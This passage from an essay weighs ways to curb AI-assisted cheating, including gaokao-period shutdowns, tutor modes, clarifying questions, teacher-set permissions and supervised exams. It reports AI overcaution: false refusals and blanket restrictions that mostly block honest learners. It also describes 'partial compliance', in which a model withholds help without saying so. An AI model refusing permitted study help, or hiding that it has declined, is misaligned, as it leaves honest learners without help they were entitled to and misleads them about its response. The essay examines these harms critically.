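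Equal reliability matters most when someone else acts on a suspicion. A misconduct panel needs to know how likely a detector's flag is to be right, and would be misled if the same flag had a 60% chance of being right for one student and an 86% chance for another. Usually nobody else acts on an assistant's refusal, because the refusal is itself the penalty. The false refusal rate matters more for honest learners, and an honest member of Blue has a reasonable complaint if she is more likely to be refused because other members cheat.

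Equalising the rates could require the assistant to guess which group each user belongs to and demand stronger evidence before refusing some of them. The US Department of Justice objects to something close to this, and the experiments with invented biographies suggest that a model that guesses users' backgrounds might use those guesses in worse ways. The assistant can avoid guessing by ignoring a weak cue for everybody. If mark allocations hardly distinguish cheats from honest users, ignoring them can reduce refusals of honest people in both groups.

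## Ways to limit cheating without guessing who is a cheat

An assistant that ignores weak cues will help some cheats it would otherwise have refused. Companies and schools can limit cheating in other ways, most of which don't require guessing about the person asking. The last step of the disparate-impact test depends on whether any of these alternatives does less harm, and the same four factors can help to judge that.

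### Switching off for everyone during an exam

A *blanket restriction* limits all users for a set time or on a set feature, without judging them individually. Chinese AI companies imposed one in June 2025 and again in June 2026, during the gaokao, the national university entrance exam that about 13 million people take each year.

In 2025 the companies blocked different things. *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* (Ding, 2025) reports that Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi stopped recognising photos during exam hours. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao still accepted photos, but would not answer questions about a picture of a test paper. *AI Also Pauses* (Asia Business Daily, 2026) reports that the main platforms told the state broadcaster CCTV they would block photo recognition and explanations of exam questions in 2026 only while the exam was in progress.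 The platforms would still answer everyday questions, but online homework tools for schoolchildren would also be restricted.

For *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？*, the journalists 伍 and 霍 (2026) went to an exam site in Shenzhen to test whether AI apps would answer questions from images during the gaokao. At 8:30 on 7 June, before the exam began, they sent Doubao a screenshot of a mock exam paper. On an iPhone, Doubao replied that the function was closed to keep the gaokao fair and would reopen after each session. On a Huawei phone, the upload failed and a message said the image content was unacceptable. After the exam had started, Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek refused the same screenshot.

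Since the screenshot came from a mock paper, a student revising honestly for next year's gaokao would presumably have got the same replies. Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025) also reports complaints from university students who couldn't use the tools for their own work. One wrote on the social network Weibo that they would have to download ChatGPT again because DeepSeek no longer accepted pictures.

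Almost everyone the restriction blocks is innocent, so it does terribly on the measure used earlier, the share of refusals that are false. But each refusal does little harm. Suppose a student works with an assistant for 500 hours a year, and 10 of those hours fall during gaokao sessions. She loses 2% of her time with it, about the same as the share of honest requests that models refused in the study of scientific misconduct. Unlike a learner who gets an ordinary refusal, she knows when the help will return, and she can ask again that evening without explaining herself. She also won't be blocked more often than her classmates because of how she writes.

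The burden isn't perfectly equal. A student with a tutor can manage more easily without the assistant, and a photo matters more to a foreign student who can't yet type Chinese characters quickly. A university student whose own exam is that afternoon may not be able to wait. For most people, though, the delay is only a few hours, so their losses are unlikely to differ much.

It is unclear how much cheating the shutdown prevents, since exam centres already ban phones and use signal jammers. World Journal's *豆包、騰訊元寶…中國高考期間 多家AI平台證實禁識圖答題* (2026) notes that no case of AI cheating had become public, and that some parents thought the measure excessive. Xie Yongjiang, who studies internet law in Beijing, defends the shutdown in 聯合新聞網's *大陸高考6月7、8日舉行 多家AI平台涉及考試功能將「限時上鎖」* (2026) because AI could magnify any small lapse in exam security. His argument seems reasonable when the precaution does so little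 harm, though a candidate who smuggled in a phone could still try a foreign chatbot or send the questions to a friend.

The method only works because the gaokao takes place on a few known days and the largest companies all take part. It might also work for other national exams with fixed times. But a university may hold hundreds of exams over three weeks, and blocking exam questions for that whole period would cut off honest students just when they are revising. The method also doesn't suit coursework, which has no exam hours.

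### Tutor modes

A *tutor mode* is a setting that makes an assistant give hints and questions before, or instead of, finished answers, whoever is asking. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer one. ChatGPT's study mode follows written instructions to ask guiding questions, give hints and check understanding. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) warns that relying on such instructions makes its behaviour somewhat inconsistent. If a student asks for the answer outright, ChatGPT replies that working it out is a better way to learn, according to Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025). Claude's learning mode also uses questions to lead people towards a solution. Anthropic launched it for universities in April 2025 and opened it to all users of the Claude app that August, according to TechBriefly's *Anthropic expands Claude AI learning mode availability* (2025).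 Google's version, Guided Learning, breaks problems into steps.

Users can leave all three at any time. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), a review of Gemini for schools by an American non-profit, calls this the biggest problem with Guided Learning. The testers also found that students hardly needed to leave, because Guided Learning would write essays and complete uploaded worksheets. Other AI tools are just as easy to reach. Torney's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* reports that the AI features in ordinary Google Search completed all 180 homework assignments in a test, and that schools can't turn those features off.

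An optional tutor mode suits the woman with the mechanics paper because she can turn it off. She can try the hints first, and if she is still stuck at midnight, she can switch back and read the solution. The mode causes no false refusals, but students who want to cheat can turn it off too.

If a school or parent could lock the mode, fewer students would copy, but a learner without an answer key might never find out whether her answer was right. The restricted chatbot in the Turkish trial described earlier confirmed correct answers and still protected exam scores, which suggests a way to reduce that harm. A locked mode could also show the full solution after several serious attempts. Students could fake the attempts, but that takes longer than pasting in a question.

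Using a tutor mode also takes more reading and writing than getting a finished answer, which is harder in a second language. Common Sense Media found that Gemini's replies averaged an eleventh-grade reading level (about age sixteen). The pupils in *Voice-Based Chatbots for English Speaking Practice in Multilingual Low-Resource Indian Schools* (2026) spoke English at about a second-grade level, and their teachers said long chatbot messages could overwhelm them.

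Vague questions are another difficulty. An educator who tried study mode for Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* found that it helped more when the question was more specific. A learner who can only write "I not understand this part" tells it little about what confuses her. Shorter messages from the tutor would help her, as would letting her answer its questions in her first language.

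In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes "Study Hours", which turn study mode on by default at times a teenager or parent chooses, without guessing who is cheating. The teen version also has homework reminders, which do involve guessing. They appear when a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment and redirect them to study mode. These reminders can be wrong for the same reasons as a suspicion-based refusal, though they do much less harm if the teenager can ignore them.

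OpenAI can also put adults in the teen version of ChatGPT by mistake, because it estimates age partly from how people use ChatGPT. Someone who asks school-level questions in simple English might look like a teenager. Misclassified adults can leave the teen version by verifying their age, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*.

There is little public evidence that any of these products reduces cheating. An OpenAI manager said randomised trials of study mode had shown gains in performance, but declined to share figures with Engadget (*ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*).

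### Asking one question first

Before responding, an assistant could also ask whether the student wants a full solution, a hint, or a check of their own attempt. This wouldn't imply that the student is cheating, and it might lead a few students who would have copied to choose the hint, though cheats who want the full solution would still get it. Asking whether the work is for practice or will be marked has the drawbacks of questions about intent discussed earlier.

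Current models may need training to ask when a request is unclear. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models could recognise that a question was ambiguous, but they typically answered more than 95% of the time and rarely asked for clarification.

Either question favours people who can explain themselves easily. *Foreign Domestic Workers' Perspectives on an LLM-Based Emotional Support tool* (2026), a small interview study of a chatbot, found that three participants at first struggled to write detailed prompts in English. Four others communicated well despite limited English, often in short or broken sentences. This suggests that a brief reply can be enough if the assistant infers the rest. The assistant should also avoid treating a confused reply as an evasive one. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), a test of how models handle clarification, includes simulated users who refuse to answer or change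 the subject, and a learner who misreads the question could look much like them.

How often the assistant asks questions also matters. Suppose a group of fluent writers and a group of less fluent writers, neither with other help, each send 100 honest exam-style requests, and the assistant would refuse 2 from each group. As in the earlier example, 60% of refusals leave the person without help. Suppose also that when the assistant asks a question instead, 1% of fluent writers and 5% of less fluent writers give up, and everyone else gets help.

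| Invented policy | Fluent writers left without help | Less fluent writers left without help |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse 2 requests | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Ask about all 100 requests | 1 | 5 |
| Ask only about the 2 it would have refused | 0.02 | 0.1 |

Asking everybody leaves four times as many less fluent writers without help here as refusing does, even though it looks like the more equal policy. If the assistant asks only the people it would otherwise refuse, very few in either group go without help, but it is again acting on suspicion. Answer buttons would probably reduce the number who give up, because learners could respond without writing anything and the assistant could show the buttons in their first language.

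### Explaining the answer, or the refusal

An AI could also solve the problem and explain each step, perhaps adding a similar problem to try. The woman with the mechanics paper would get everything she asked for, in simpler English if she wanted it. A cheat would get the same help, and could use the explanation to defend his work to a suspicious teacher. The trials of worked solutions suggest that this approach may help people learn, but it does little to limit cheating.

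An assistant should sometimes refuse, for example when a user says he is sitting an exam. In *EduGuardBench*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared how 14 models refused harmful or dishonest requests from students. They called a refusal "flimsy" if it was easy to get around or hinted at another route, "standard" if it declined clearly but explained little beyond the rules, and "educational" if it also explained the real risks or ethical principles. Claude 3.7 had the highest reported rate of educational refusals, at 64.5%, compared with 14.5% for DeepSeek-V3. Models were most likely to comply when the request involved academic misconduct.

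Jiang and colleagues consider the educational refusal ideal, which makes sense because the requests in their study sought improper help. But an honest learner who gets one still has no solution, and she has had to read a lecture about something she wasn't doing. She may even conclude that studying old papers with an AI is wrong.

The model would serve her better if it explained how to get help when it refuses: "This looks like a question from a live exam. If it's an old paper, tell me and I'll go through it with you." She could then get help with one short sentence, but so could a cheat, so the benchmark might well class this refusal as flimsy. Training a model to score well on such a test could therefore make it harder for honest students to get help after a mistaken refusal. A fairer test would include honest students and count how many of them eventually got help.

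An assistant that refuses should at least say so. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive refusals, describes "partial compliance", in which a model gives general information without specific guidance and never says it is declining. A learner who doesn't realise the assistant has held something back won't know to explain herself or try elsewhere.

### Permissions set by a teacher or institution

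If a teacher could tell the assistant what help is allowed, it wouldn't have to guess. She might allow full solutions for practice sheets, hints for graded ones, and corrections to students' English on both. A student who wanted her Vietnamese paragraph translated then wouldn't have to argue, in English, that her course permits it.

Google has built part of such a system. Since August 2026, students whose schools allow it can choose an assignment in Google Classroom, and Gemini will use the teacher's instructions and course materials as context, according to Google (2026). The controls Google describes determine who can use Gemini, not how much it helps with each assignment. Teachers can give students a customised version of Gemini, but Common Sense Media found in January that teachers couldn't stop students from using the standard version.

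A student's access to an AI tool also isn't good evidence that a teacher has approved its use. Google turned on the new Classroom feature by default in schools that already gave students Gemini, and several administrators learned of the change only afterwards, according to Torney. Permissions can replace guessing only if someone at the school chooses them deliberately.

Nobody seems to have measured whether teacher-set permissions reduce cheating or false refusals. The permissions can't stop a student from opening another assistant, but they might be more reliable than a student's own claim to have permission, since OpenAI ranks a developer's instructions above a user's.

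The woman with the mechanics paper has no teacher to set permissions. If assistants began to treat a missing permission as a sign of cheating, enrolled students would benefit but people studying alone would be worse off. Universities could help by stating on old papers that anyone may study them with AI. A cheat could paste the same notice above a live exam question, but an assistant with web search could check whether the paper was already public.

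### Moving marks into supervised settings

Schools can also base marks on work that students do under supervision, without AI. A student who had an AI assistant solve every practice question would then gain marks only from what she learned. This removes most of the reason for assistants to refuse to solve practice questions, because doing so no longer gives anyone an unfair advantage.

Homework marks have become a poor guide to what students can do alone. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 over 30 months, using differences in when students began using AI to estimate its effects. Adopting AI raised homework scores by 18% and cut the time spent on homework by 30%, but scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. The researchers did not randomly assign AI, so other differences between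 students could explain part of this. Still, a teacher who looked only at homework would have thought the students were improving.

Supervised exams prevent copied homework from earning marks, but the results also show that they don't stop students from copying it and learning less. Scores in the high-stakes entrance exams eventually fell by 18% and 24%.

Supervised exams have a clear advantage for under-resourced learners because richer students can't hand in work by a paid ghostwriter or an educated parent, though they can still pay for tutoring beforehand. But exams make a student's result depend on a few hours. Ding notes that a misstep in the gaokao can mean another year of school, which is hardest on families who can't afford it.

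Non-native speakers may lose more from the change to timed exams, because at home they can look up words and reread a paragraph the next day. Suppose a one-hour exam contains 1,500 words of text. A native speaker who reads 200 words a minute needs seven and a half minutes to read it and 40 to write a good answer, which leaves about 12 minutes to spare. A non-native speaker who knows the subject equally well but reads at half that speed needs 15 minutes to read and 55 to write, so she runs out of time with 10 minutes of work left.

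Giving everyone 75 minutes for the exam would let both native speakers and second-language writers finish, and the school wouldn't have to decide whose English was weak enough to deserve extra time. Plainer exam questions and permission to use a dictionary would also help. There seems to be little direct evidence on how much second-language writers lose when exams replace coursework, so a school that makes the change should compare these students' marks before and after.

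Some work, such as a dissertation, takes months and can't be done in an exam hall, and a course that dropped it would no longer teach students to carry out a long project. The school could instead question each student about the finished work, but a student who wrote every word herself might struggle to defend it aloud in her second language. Letting her write her answers under supervision, with her notes beside her, would test whether she understands the work without depending so much on how well she speaks.
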